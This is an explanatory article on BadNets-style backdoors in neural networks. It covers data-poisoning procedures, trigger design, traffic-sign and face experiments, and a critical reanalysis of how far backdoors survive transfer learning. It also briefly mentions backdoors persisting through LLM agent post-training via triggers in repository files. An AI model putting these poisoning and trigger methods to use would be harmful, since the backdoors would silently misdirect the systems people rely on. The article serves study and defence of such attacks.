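# BadNets backdoors and whether they survive fine-tuning and transfer learning

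## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and who could plant one?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule, learned in training, that changes the network's behaviour only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its users expect. The standard example is a program that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car. It recognises stop signs correctly unless they have a certain sticker, known only to the person who planted the backdoor, in which case it reads them as speed limit signs.

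Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a sign reader in *BadNets*, the paper that gave backdoored networks their nickname. They also reported that the backdoor still did damage after the network was retrained for a different task. The second finding has wider consequences because many people adapt networks that somebody else trained. If adapting a network reliably removed backdoors, its origin would matter much less.

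Attacks on training data predate BadNets. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known one to 2006, when Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues used fake network traffic to mislead programs that learn to recognise computer worms (*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*). In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a popular spam filter useless by controlling 1% of the messages it learned from (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). In December 2017, independently of the BadNets group, Chen, Liu and colleagues demonstrated an attack that is harder to notice than a useless spam filter. Their face-recognition system worked normally until someone put on a particular pair of glasses (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*).

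### Training, and training again

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible class. The class with the highest probability is its answer. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. It then passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The network learns its weights during training. A clean sign classifier and a backdoored one can have the same architecture, meaning the same number and shape of layers, and differ only in their weights.

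Training a network means finding weights that make its predictions accurate. The trainer needs labelled examples and a loss function, which gives a prediction a low score if the network assigned a high probability to the correct label and a high score if it did not. Nobody can solve directly for the weights with the lowest total loss, so trainers use gradient descent. They use calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each weight would reduce the loss on a batch of examples. Then they move all the weights a small step in those directions and repeat with another batch.

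An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data because the total loss is a sum over all the examples. In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of triggers for image classifiers, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) write the poisoned loss as the loss over the honest examples plus the loss over the attacker's, with no term that distinguishes them. Gradient descent reduces both. It changes a weight only if doing so would alter the loss on the current examples, so later training on clean examples may do little to remove a backdoor that they don't activate.

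Networks for images usually begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes. The final layers are fully connected, which means every unit takes in all the activations of the layer before. These layers use the detected shapes to predict the image's class.

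Training a neural network from scratch can take weeks on many processors. People can avoid this by starting with a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a general task and published, and continuing the training on their own data. This is called fine-tuning. Reusing a network for a different task is called transfer learning. With image networks, the user often freezes the convolutional layers, so that further training cannot change them, and replaces and trains only the fully connected layers. This may take only a few hours on a single graphics processor. The frozen layers keep the publisher's weights, including any the publisher altered to plant a backdoor.

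### The formal definition

Gu and colleagues define the attack in terms of a user and a trainer. The user either sends out an architecture and some data for training, or downloads a trained model. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they keep back a validation set of labelled examples that the trainer never sees, and accept the network only if its accuracy on that set reaches some level *a*.

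Let F be the network that an honest trainer would have returned, and G the one that the attacker returns. Let P be a function of the attacker's choosing that gives 1 for any input x that contains the trigger and 0 for any other. The attacker wants two things:

- The accuracy of G on the user's validation set is at least a.
- For every x with P(x) = 1, G(x) = l(x), where l(x) is a label different from F(x).

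The user accepts the network because it meets the first condition, and the second condition causes the harm. The two barely conflict, because the user's validation images do not contain the trigger and the user does not know what trigger to test for. P can be a sticker, a bright pixel in a corner, a pair of glasses, or anything else the network can learn to recognise.

The second condition compares G with an honest network rather than with the correct labels, because an error that both networks make is not evidence of a backdoor. For example, a sticker that covers half a sign may confuse any sign classifier.

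In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, such as "speed limit" for every stop sign with the sticker. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants accuracy to collapse when the trigger appears, so any wrong answer will do. The distinction matters for transfer learning because a network retrained for a new task has new labels, which may not include the one the attacker chose. For this case, Gu and colleagues use a weaker criterion than producing a chosen answer. The retrained network must do well on the new task and, wherever P(x) = 1, give a different answer from a network retrained from an honest model.

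The backdoor has to fit inside the network's weights. Adding a separate trigger detector would be easy, but a user who specified the architecture would see it.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, often imperceptible changes that make a network err. The longer journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) explains that an adversarial example exploits an honestly trained network, while a backdoor requires a maliciously trained one. To fool an honestly trained sign reader, an attacker must search for a sticker pattern that it happens to misread. An attacker who can influence the training chooses the sticker first and then trains the network to respond to it.

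However, the attacker normally has to act twice, first to plant the backdoor during training and then to present the trigger when the network is in use. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The 2017 paper still predicts that backdoors will outlast any cure for adversarial examples. Its reason is that neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially. It is hard to see how a general repair could remove that ability and leave a useful classifier.

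### Three attackers

A malicious trainer or publisher has the most power, because they can poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the publisher of a finished model controls everything except the system in which the user runs it. The user never sees the real training process but can filter inputs before they reach the model. A user who has the model's files can also train it further, which may or may not remove the backdoor.

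The same attacker appears in current work on language models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, a paper from October 2026, supposes that *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) 

attackers know the kind of task the developer has in mind and the software around the model, but have no access to the developer's training data. The developer, suspecting nothing, then trains the model further in two rounds. The trigger can sit in a file that the model will read while it works on a code repository, so the attacker need not be the one typing the prompts.

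A malicious publisher could reach many practitioners. In a survey of practitioners, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), only 24.3% said they use no third-party models, and 48.1% said they fine-tune them. Of the 32 backdoor papers the survey compared with practice, 12 studied that setting.

The second attacker can alter part of the training set, but an honest party trains the model. *Mithridates* (2023) describes the usual situation, in which the data come from many users, through crowdsourcing or scraped social media, and the resources an attacker needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, since each may require maintaining accounts and evading moderators. The most important figure is therefore the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned. The defender has more options than against a malicious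 publisher, because they can inspect and clean the data and choose how to train the model.

Chen and colleagues assumed this attacker had no knowledge of the network and could not see the other training data. In a set of around 600,000 images, five poisoned ones were enough for a backdoor triggered by one particular photograph, and about 50 for one triggered by a pattern such as the glasses. These small shares make the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was. All the poisoned photographs carried one person's name, and the training drew equally many photographs for each of 1,283 people. If that person had an average number of pictures, 50 poisoned ones made up perhaps a tenth of what the network was trained on under that name. The group also attacked a network whose first 37 layers were pretrained on clean data, so only the last layer learned from the poisoned set. The backdoors still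 worked, though a faintly blended glasses pattern needed at least ten times as many poisoned photographs.

The weakest of the three attackers can only put text on the web. Developers of language models collect web pages in bulk, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned from pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. A language model is also a classifier. It takes the text so far as input and predicts the next word or word fragment, and the correct answer is whatever comes next in the text. Whoever writes a page therefore writes both the example and its label. Nelson's spammers could not choose the label, because their messages always entered the training set as spam. But a page's author does not control whether a developer collects the page, how the model is trained, or the later stages that turn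 it into a chatbot.

### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose a user tests a backdoored sign classifier on 1,000 ordinary photographs and it gets 950 right, a clean accuracy of 95%. A network of the same design without the backdoor gets 955 right, so the backdoor lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, too little to arouse suspicion. The attacker then puts the sticker on 200 stop signs, and the backdoored network classifies 184 of them as speed limit signs, an attack success rate of 92%.

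The user then fine-tunes the network on fresh photographs without stickers, and the attacker tries the same 200 signs again. The network now classifies 46 of them, or 23%, as speed limits. Persistence is how much of the backdoor's effect remains after such training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports it as the attack success rate at the end of training, which here is 23%. It can also be expressed as a share of the original effect, here a quarter, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

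Either figure needs to be compared with an honest network's result. If an honest network misreads 6 of the 200 stickered signs as speed limits, the baseline is 3%, and the backdoor accounts for about 20 of the remaining 23 points. An untargeted attack has no target label to count, so researchers report accuracy on triggered inputs. A drop in that accuracy means little without knowing how much an honest network's accuracy drops on the same images. The BadNets result on transfer learning is an accuracy figure of this kind.

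Papers also differ in how they define a successful attack. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, whereas *Mithridates* counts an attack as successful once it reaches "non-trivial accuracy" on the backdoor task. The lower bar is often more sensible for a defender. If a face-recognition lock opens on one attempt in four for someone wearing the right glasses, an attacker who can try several times will probably get in.

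## How did BadNets put a backdoor into an image classifier?

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by data poisoning. They added images with a trigger and a wrong label to an ordinary training set, then trained an ordinary network on the mixture. They began with handwritten digits, a problem small enough that they could train many networks and look inside them, and then moved on to photographs of American traffic signs.

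### The poisoning procedure

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of the numerals 0 to 9. Its training set contains 60,000 images, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. The attack takes four steps:

1. Choose a trigger. The group used either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. They checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no honest digit can set off the backdoor by accident.
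2. Stamp the trigger on copies of a randomly chosen fraction p of the training images. With p = 0.1, this gives 6,000 stamped copies.
3. Relabel the copies. If the attacker wants the network to read every digit as the next one up, a stamped 7 gets the label 8.
4. Train the network, with its architecture unchanged, on the 60,000 originals and the 6,000 copies together.

The originals stay in the training set, so poisoned images make up 6,000 of the 66,000 images, or 9.1%, slightly less than p. In some attacks, the researchers had to adjust the step size or batch size before the training error settled, which an attacker who runs the training can also do.

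The procedure works because the mixture contains pairs of images that differ only in the trigger and the label, such as a 7 labelled 7 and its stamped copy labelled 8. The usual loss for an image is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the image's label. A network that ignores the corner pixel must return the same probabilities for both images. Its total loss on the pair is lowest when it assigns one half each to 7 and 8, which gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, on each image. A network that uses the pixel can bring both losses close to zero, so gradient descent moves the weights towards using the trigger.

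The attack depends on the wrong label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested it with correct labels on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and frogs, with 50,000 training images. They put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class. Even with the trigger on a quarter of that class's images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise a bird from its appearance, so learning the trigger would have done little to reduce its training error.

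The training set also needs clean images, which preserve the network's ordinary behaviour. In a stronger version of their attack, Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every training image of the target class. The network came to rely completely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class when it was absent.

### Two networks in one

Gu and colleagues illustrate the attacker's goal with a diagram of two networks side by side. One classifies the digit and the other only detects the trigger. A final layer merges their outputs, giving the classifier's answer unless the detector has found the trigger, in which case it gives the attacker's answer. The user would notice the extra parts, so the attacker has to encode both functions in the weights of one ordinary network.

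In the simplest kind of classifier, a backdoor can leave the answers on clean images unchanged. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results for each class and picks the class with the highest total. The corner pixel used as the trigger has a brightness of zero in every clean image, so it adds nothing to any total, whatever its weight. The attacker can therefore make its weight for the class "8" very large without affecting clean images. When the pixel is bright, that weight gives 8 the highest total.

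This trick sends every stamped image to the same class. To turn each digit into the next one, the network has to combine the trigger with the digit, which its non-linear layers allow. The hidden units of the MNIST network use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let f be the strength of the evidence that the image shows a 7, on a scale from 0 to M, and let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Two units are then enough to redirect the 7s:

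- ReLU(f + Mt − M) equals f when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. This unit feeds the answer "8".
- ReLU(f − Mt) equals f when the trigger is absent and 0 when it is present. This unit feeds the answer "7".

With a pair like this for each digit, 20 units can do what the merging layer does. Training may not produce this exact arrangement, but the network's first fully connected layer has 512 units, more than enough for a similar one.

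Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, develop a theory of this spare room, which they describe as room to learn two classifiers in one. Some inputs, such as digits with a bright corner pixel, practically never occur in ordinary data. The theory's central quantity, memorisation capacity, is the largest number of separate sets of such inputs to which a type of classifier can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly. A backdoor uses some of this capacity, and the theory identifies problems that have none, where the attack cannot succeed.

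In the simple linear case, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the classifier's complexity and the desired success rate, and does not grow with the number of clean examples. The poisoned examples can therefore be a very small share of a large dataset. If the classifier has far more dimensions than the data use, a random pattern will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know what the data look like.

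These proofs cover two-class problems and assume that the learner finds the best possible fit to its training data. Gradient descent on a deep network isn't guaranteed to find that fit, so the evidence for real networks has to come from experiments. Abad and colleagues compared four standard image networks and found that VGG, which has the most units, was usually the easiest to backdoor. This is some evidence that capacity matters in real networks too.

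### Handwritten digits

The network that Gu and colleagues used for MNIST has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and classifies 99.5% of digits correctly when trained on clean data. They first tried to make it read one particular digit as another, for example a 1 as a 5, when a single-pixel trigger was added to the image. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits.

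All 90 attacks worked. An answer on a stamped image counts as an error if it differs from the attacker's label, so a low error rate means a successful attack. The highest error rate was 0.09%, for the attack meant to make the network read 1s as 5s. MNIST's test set has 10,000 images, about a thousand for each digit, so even the least successful attack failed on roughly one image. On clean images, the 2019 journal version by Gu and colleagues reports error rates between 0.45% and 0.67% for the backdoored networks, compared with 0.5% for the network without a backdoor, so a user who tested only clean images would not have noticed the attack.

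BadNets also describes an all-to-all attack, in which a network is trained to read every stamped digit as the next one up. The network failed to do this on 0.56% of stamped images. It misread 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the honestly trained network. That difference is two images in 10,000, too small to suggest that poisoning helps.

The all-to-all attack is the better test of the two-networks picture because the network must recognise each digit to add one to it. To read 1s as 5s, a network could output "5" whenever it detects the bright pixel and ignore the rest of the image. In the all-to-all attack, error rates on stamped images ranged from 0.18% to 0.99% across digits, close to the honestly trained network's range of 0.10% to 1.19% on clean images. Most of the few errors may therefore come from digits that are hard to read, not from the trigger failing.

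The group also tested poisoning 10%, 33% and 50% of the training data. More poison made the backdoor more reliable and the network slightly worse on clean images, but 10% was already enough. They had little reason to look for the minimum, because their attacker runs the training and can use any number of poisoned images. When Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, they produced a very effective backdoor by poisoning only 75 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.15%.

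### Traffic signs

A car's camera photographs the whole street, so the software must find the signs before it can classify them. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network with three parts. Convolutional layers extract features from the photograph, a second part proposes regions that might contain a sign, and fully connected layers classify each region as a stop sign, a speed limit sign, a warning sign or no sign. The dataset has 8,612 images of American traffic signs, with a box marking the position of each sign.

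The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note. The group pasted them digitally onto the lower part of the signs. They used each sign's bounding box to scale the sticker, but could not match the angle from which the camera saw the sign. For the targeted attack, they changed the labels of stop signs that had a sticker to speed limit signs.

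The table gives the results in per cent. The middle columns are accuracy on clean images, and the last is the attack success rate.

| Network | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Average | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | not reported |
| Yellow square | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
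| Flower | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 93.7 |

The paper does not report how often the honest network mistakes a stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit sign, so the success rates lack a baseline. In another test, however, the honest network correctly classified 81.3% of stop signs with a yellow square, so it can have mistaken at most 18.7% of them for speed limit signs. The backdoor therefore accounts for at least 71 percentage points of the 90.3% success rate.

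On clean images of speed limit signs, the backdoored networks were less accurate than the honest one, by 5.4 points with the yellow square, 12 with the bomb and 3.6 with the flower. This weakens the paper's claim that they are as good as the honest network on clean images, which is based on average accuracy. The averages are also higher than the unweighted means of the three classes, presumably because speed limit signs make up a small part of the test images. A user who required 88% accuracy overall would have rejected the bomb network but accepted the other two, unless the user checked each class separately and knew what accuracy to expect.

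It is not clear why accuracy fell most on speed limit signs. All the falsely labeled images went into that class, which may have made it less distinct from the others. However, its accuracy fell almost as much, from 88.3% to 83.2%, in an attack that spread the false labels over all three classes, so it may just have been the easiest class to disrupt.

In the untargeted attack, the group gave each sign with a yellow square a wrong label chosen at random. The backdoored network's accuracy on these signs was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for the honestly trained network. Its accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, compared with 90.0%, which the paper describes as only marginally lower. A network that guessed at random whenever it saw a yellow square would still be right about a third of the time. To be wrong almost always, the network has to recognise the sign and then avoid the correct label, much as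 the all-to-all network had to recognise a digit before adding one.

The group then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, although the stickers in its training images had been added digitally.

A single photograph of a stop sign is weak evidence, but a larger study of faces supports the result. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers wearing seven everyday objects and used the photographs to poison face-recognition networks by the BadNets method. With a quarter of the training images poisoned, six of the objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and dot stickers, had success rates of at least 98% on one standard network. Earrings reached only 69%, and clean accuracy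 fell to 92%. Wenger and colleagues traced the earrings' lower success rate to their position, because face-recognition networks depend mostly on the centre of the face and earrings hang at its edge. They also found, consistent with the stop-sign result, that a network poisoned with digitally added objects responds to the real ones.

### Inside the backdoored networks

Gu and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the networks' layers. In the digit networks with the all-to-all backdoor, pictures of the first layer's filters showed some that appeared dedicated to the trigger, as one might expect for a bright pixel that is always in the same corner, since a single small filter can detect it.

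The sign networks had no such filters. The group suggests this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. The network may instead build its sticker detector over several layers, as it does for other shapes.

The researchers found traces of the backdoor in the last convolutional layer by comparing its average activations over clean images with those over images with the sticker. Three distinct groups of neurons, the individual units of a network, differed between the two, while the others looked the same. The paper describes these groups as active if and only if the backdoor is present, but averages do not rule out exceptions on individual images. The neurons are in a part of the network that users often freeze when they adapt it to a new task, and the researchers later used them to strengthen their attack on a network retrained for Swedish signs.

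Abad and colleagues later found a similar difference between clean and patched photographs, using a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. On clean photographs, their backdoored networks relied on the same regions as networks without a backdoor. When a patch was present, the most influential region shifted to the patch in three of the four types of network.

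### How far the results reach

The experiments show that the attack is possible under conditions that favor the attacker. Almost any network does well on MNIST, and the dataset's black background makes a bright pixel stand out. The sign classifier had only three classes, while a practical one would need dozens. Most importantly, the attacker controlled the training and could change the settings until the backdoor worked.

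A BadNets attacker can also train many networks and deliver the best one. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), which is mainly about hiding a backdoor in the architecture itself, allows for this by comparing against the best of 50 BadNets attempts on CIFAR-10. On clean images, the chosen BadNet had an accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 81.4% for a network without a backdoor. With the trigger, the BadNet's accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing among ten classes, while the other network's fell only to 77.8%.

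An attacker who can only poison the data may succeed much less often. Abad and colleagues let their attacker poison at most 2% of the training images and had the victim train only the final layers of a pretrained network. Even on MNIST, with the AlexNet network, white patches 4% or 6% as wide as the image succeeded only about 10% of the time, while patches 8% as wide could succeed 80% of the time. Black patches in the corners had little effect on any of the networks because they blended into the background. No colour or position was best for every dataset, and patch size mattered more than the number of poisoned images.

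An attacker of this kind also has to get the poisoned images past whoever prepares the data, and a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" is easy to spot. Turner and colleagues hid 100 BadNets-style images among 50,000 and ranked them all with a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 most suspicious. Later attacks made the trigger harder to see, kept the correct label, or did both. Chen and colleagues had already blended faint patterns into whole photographs in 2017, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists triggers that look like reflections and triggers that a second network designs for each image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. Human inspectors took 38.6% of the warped images for clean ones,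 compared with 8.7% of images with a patch. Subtle triggers can be harder to plant, however. With 2% of the data poisoned, Abad and colleagues measured a success rate of at most 59% for WaNet and 99% for a patch. To keep the correct labels, Turner and colleagues distorted the poisoned images just enough to make their content hard to classify, which left the trigger as the easiest clue. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. *Narcissus* (2022) needed to alter at most 0.05% of the training data, and the attacker only had to know some examples of the target class. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a faint grid of alternating lighter and darker pixels as its trigger, which stands out statistically because neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be alike. On CIFAR-10, it achieved a success rate of 95.72% with 20 correctly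 labelled photographs, in which no pixel changed by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels.

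## Did the BadNets backdoor survive transfer learning?

The backdoor partly survived. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored American sign network to classify Swedish signs, and a sticker still lowered its accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than it lowered a clean network's. However, they did not show that the attacker could still choose which wrong answer the network gave. The 25% drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract comes from a stronger version of the attack, in which they also altered some of the network's weights by hand.

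### From American signs to Swedish ones

In this experiment, the victim downloads the American network from an online repository. The Swedish dataset has five categories of sign and the American network has only three, so the victim has to replace the last layer. The victim freezes the convolutional layers, as is usual, and trains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. This method relies on the convolutional layers picking out shapes useful for both tasks, which is a reasonable assumption for two sets of traffic signs.

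For comparison, the group put an American network trained on clean data through the same process. They then tested both Swedish networks on signs with and without the trigger. They do not state outright which backdoored American network they used, but it was probably the one from the untargeted attack, because they follow that network's trigger neurons through the retraining. That network had learned to give a random wrong answer for any sign with a sticker.

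The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows, in percentage points, the drop in accuracy the sticker caused in the backdoored network minus the drop it caused in the honestly trained one.

| Category | Honest, clean | Honest, sticker | BadNet, clean | BadNet, sticker | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 17.5 |
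| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 4.0 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 40.9 | 5.3 |
| Other | 59.3 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 14.8 |
| Average | 72.7 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 10.8 |

On average, the sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. It also lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points, so the backdoor accounts for the other 10.8. Comparing the two networks only on signs with stickers gives a smaller effect, 8.6 points, because the backdoored network happened to be 2.2 points more accurate on signs without them. The backdoored network misread about 38% of the signs with stickers, and the honest network about 30%.

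Only a small part of the backdoor's effect survived transfer learning. In the untargeted attack on American traffic signs, the sticker had lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 85.1 percentage points, compared with 8 for the clean network. If that backdoored network was the one retrained, about a seventh of the effect remained.

The individual rows are less reliable than the average. On clean mandatory signs, the backdoored network scores 13.7 points higher than the honest one, which the backdoor can hardly explain. Chance differences between training runs may be that large, and the paper gives only one set of scores for each network. The backdoored network's larger loss in all five categories is more convincing. On warning signs, though, the honest network also lost 17.3 points, so most of the backdoored network's 22.6-point loss may be unrelated to the backdoor.

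The result also falls well short of the paper's formal goal, which was for the two retrained networks to disagree on every input with the trigger. If the average accuracies are shares of the same test images, the backdoored network classified 61.6% of them correctly and the honest network 70.2%. The two networks must then have agreed on the correct answer for at least 31.8% of the images (61.6 + 70.2 − 100).

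### Why the sticker still had an effect

The American network's trigger neurons are in its last convolutional layer. The victim froze that layer and all earlier ones, so those layers compute the same responses after retraining as before. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the trigger neurons also respond to stickers on Swedish signs. The response may be weaker than for American signs, because in the journal version's plots, the colour scale for the difference in response between signs with and without stickers goes up to about 40 for American signs and about 15 for Swedish ones.

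The new fully connected layers receive this signal but were not trained to respond to it. A unit in the first of these layers computes z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b, where each a is the activation of a neuron in the layer below and b is a constant. Gradient descent changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to aᵢ. If a trigger neuron's activation aᵢ is zero on every clean Swedish sign, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is also zero, so the weight stays near its random initial value.

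When a sticker appears, aᵢ becomes large and adds wᵢaᵢ to the unit's total. Since wᵢ is essentially random, this raises some units and lowers others, by amounts unrelated to the traffic sign. This sometimes changes the network's output, but often does not. The old fully connected layers, which the victim threw away, linked the sticker to the wrong outputs the attacker wanted. The retrained network should therefore make more mistakes when a sticker is present, but not necessarily those particular mistakes.

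### Where the 25% comes from

If the trigger neurons disturb the new layers, making those neurons respond more strongly should increase the disturbance. Before publishing the American network, the attacker can multiply the weights that feed these neurons by a factor k. In Gu et al. (2019), the attacker also multiplies their biases, the constants added to each neuron's weighted sum. The neurons use ReLU, and ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for any positive k, so each activation becomes exactly k times as large. The 2017 version mentions only the weights, but both versions report the same scores, so the later one probably describes the same procedure more fully.

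The group made a new American network for each value of k and retrained it on Swedish signs. The table compares the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, with that of the honest Swedish network, which scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with stickers.

| k | Clean | Sticker | Clean, compared with honest | Sticker, compared with honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | +2.2 | −8.6 |
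| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | −1.4 | −20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | −4.4 | −25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | −7.4 | −29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | −10.3 | −35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | −11.9 | −37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | −13.3 | −39.4 |

The paper highlights k = 20, where it reports that accuracy on images with the trigger drops by more than 25%. This matches the 25.1-percentage-point gap between the strengthened network and the honest one on those images, a loss of about 36% of the honest network's accuracy. Part of the gap exists because the strengthened network is worse at reading signs in general. Adding a sticker lowered its accuracy by 23.2 points and the honest network's by 2.5, so the trigger itself accounts for 20.7 points.

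According to the paper, this strengthening lowered clean accuracy by only 3%, but its own table shows a larger drop. At k = 20, clean accuracy was 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below that of the backdoored network without strengthening. The 3% may be the drop from k = 10 to k = 20, which is exactly 3 points. An attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion would probably prefer k = 10, which does most of the damage and leaves clean accuracy only 1.4 points below the honest network's. Raising k beyond 50 gains the attacker little, because the gap in accuracy between clean signs and signs with stickers stays at about 28 points while accuracy on both keeps falling.

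The falling clean accuracy also casts doubt on the paper's claim that the trigger neurons are active only when the trigger is present. Multiplying a zero activation by k leaves it at zero, so strengthening neurons that are inactive on clean signs should not lower accuracy on those signs. If the attacker scaled both weights and biases, as the 2019 paper describes, at least some of these neurons must therefore respond to clean Swedish signs too.

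A careful victim might notice the tampering even earlier by testing the downloaded network on American signs. Its original fully connected layers were trained with the trigger neurons at normal strength, so any response those neurons have to clean signs would now be k times as strong. The 2019 paper lists high accuracy on the original task as one of the attacker's goals, but neither version reports the strengthened networks' accuracy on American signs.

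### How the wording changed

The abstract of the full 2017 paper says the backdoor persists after retraining for "another task" and causes a 25% drop in accuracy when the trigger is present. It does not mention the strengthening. In a shorter workshop version from the same year, Gu and colleagues specify the task as Swedish sign detection in the abstract, and later ask whether backdoors persist in a "new (but related) task". That qualification matters because the experiment covers only one pair of tasks, both involving traffic signs.

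The 2019 abstract reports a 25% drop in accuracy "for the new task" but leaves out the condition that the trigger is present. Taken literally, this would mean that the network had become much worse at reading all Swedish signs, and a user who tested it would probably reject it. The introduction includes the condition, but it gives the 25% figure before presenting strengthening as a way to make the attack even more effective. A reader would naturally conclude that the unstrengthened backdoor caused the 25% drop. The drop without strengthening was 13.3 points, 2.5 of which also occurred in the honest network.

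Other researchers' summaries of the finding seem to contradict each other. The overview *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) says that the backdoor "still survives after transfer learning", without limiting this to frozen layers or related tasks. But Yao, Li and colleagues wrote in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) that transfer learning completely disrupts the rules of an ordinary backdoor, because the attacker's target label is not yet in the model when the attacker plants the backdoor. They designed their own attack to avoid this problem.

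These two accounts are easier to reconcile if survival can mean either that the trigger still produces the attacker's chosen wrong answer, as a targeted attack requires, or only that it still causes errors, which is enough for an untargeted attack. The Swedish experiment is evidence that the trigger still causes errors after retraining. The paper does not report which wrong answers the retrained network gave, so it cannot show whether the errors went to any one category.

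The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the experiment's scope more accurately. It limits the finding to cases where the user retrains only the final fully connected layer, and adds that fine-tuning the whole network virtually eliminates such backdoors. That limit is slightly too narrow, since Gu and colleagues retrained three layers, and they did not test fine-tuning the whole network.

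### Later tests of the same question

Other experiments also suggest that after transfer learning, a trigger is more likely to still reduce accuracy than to still produce the attacker's chosen answer. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes another early attack, whose trigger was designed to activate particular neurons. After transfer learning, that trigger still reduced accuracy "to some extent", much as the sticker did on Swedish signs.

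*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tests more clearly whether a backdoor still produces the attacker's chosen answer after transfer learning. In split learning, clients and a server each hold part of a network and train it together. The researchers took a digit classifier with a backdoor that worked 100% of the time, joined its two parts, and trained only the last fully connected layer on clean data. When the new task was again to read MNIST digits, the attack success rate fell to 57.41%. It was 0.25% on EMNIST, an extended set of handwritten characters, and 3.2% on FMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing.

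The researchers concluded that the backdoor does not survive transfer learning. This is hard to dispute for the attacker's chosen label, at least in the network they tested. The targeted attack failed even with nearly the whole network frozen and the task unchanged. But the researchers did not report accuracy on images with the trigger, so the trigger could still have caused other errors.

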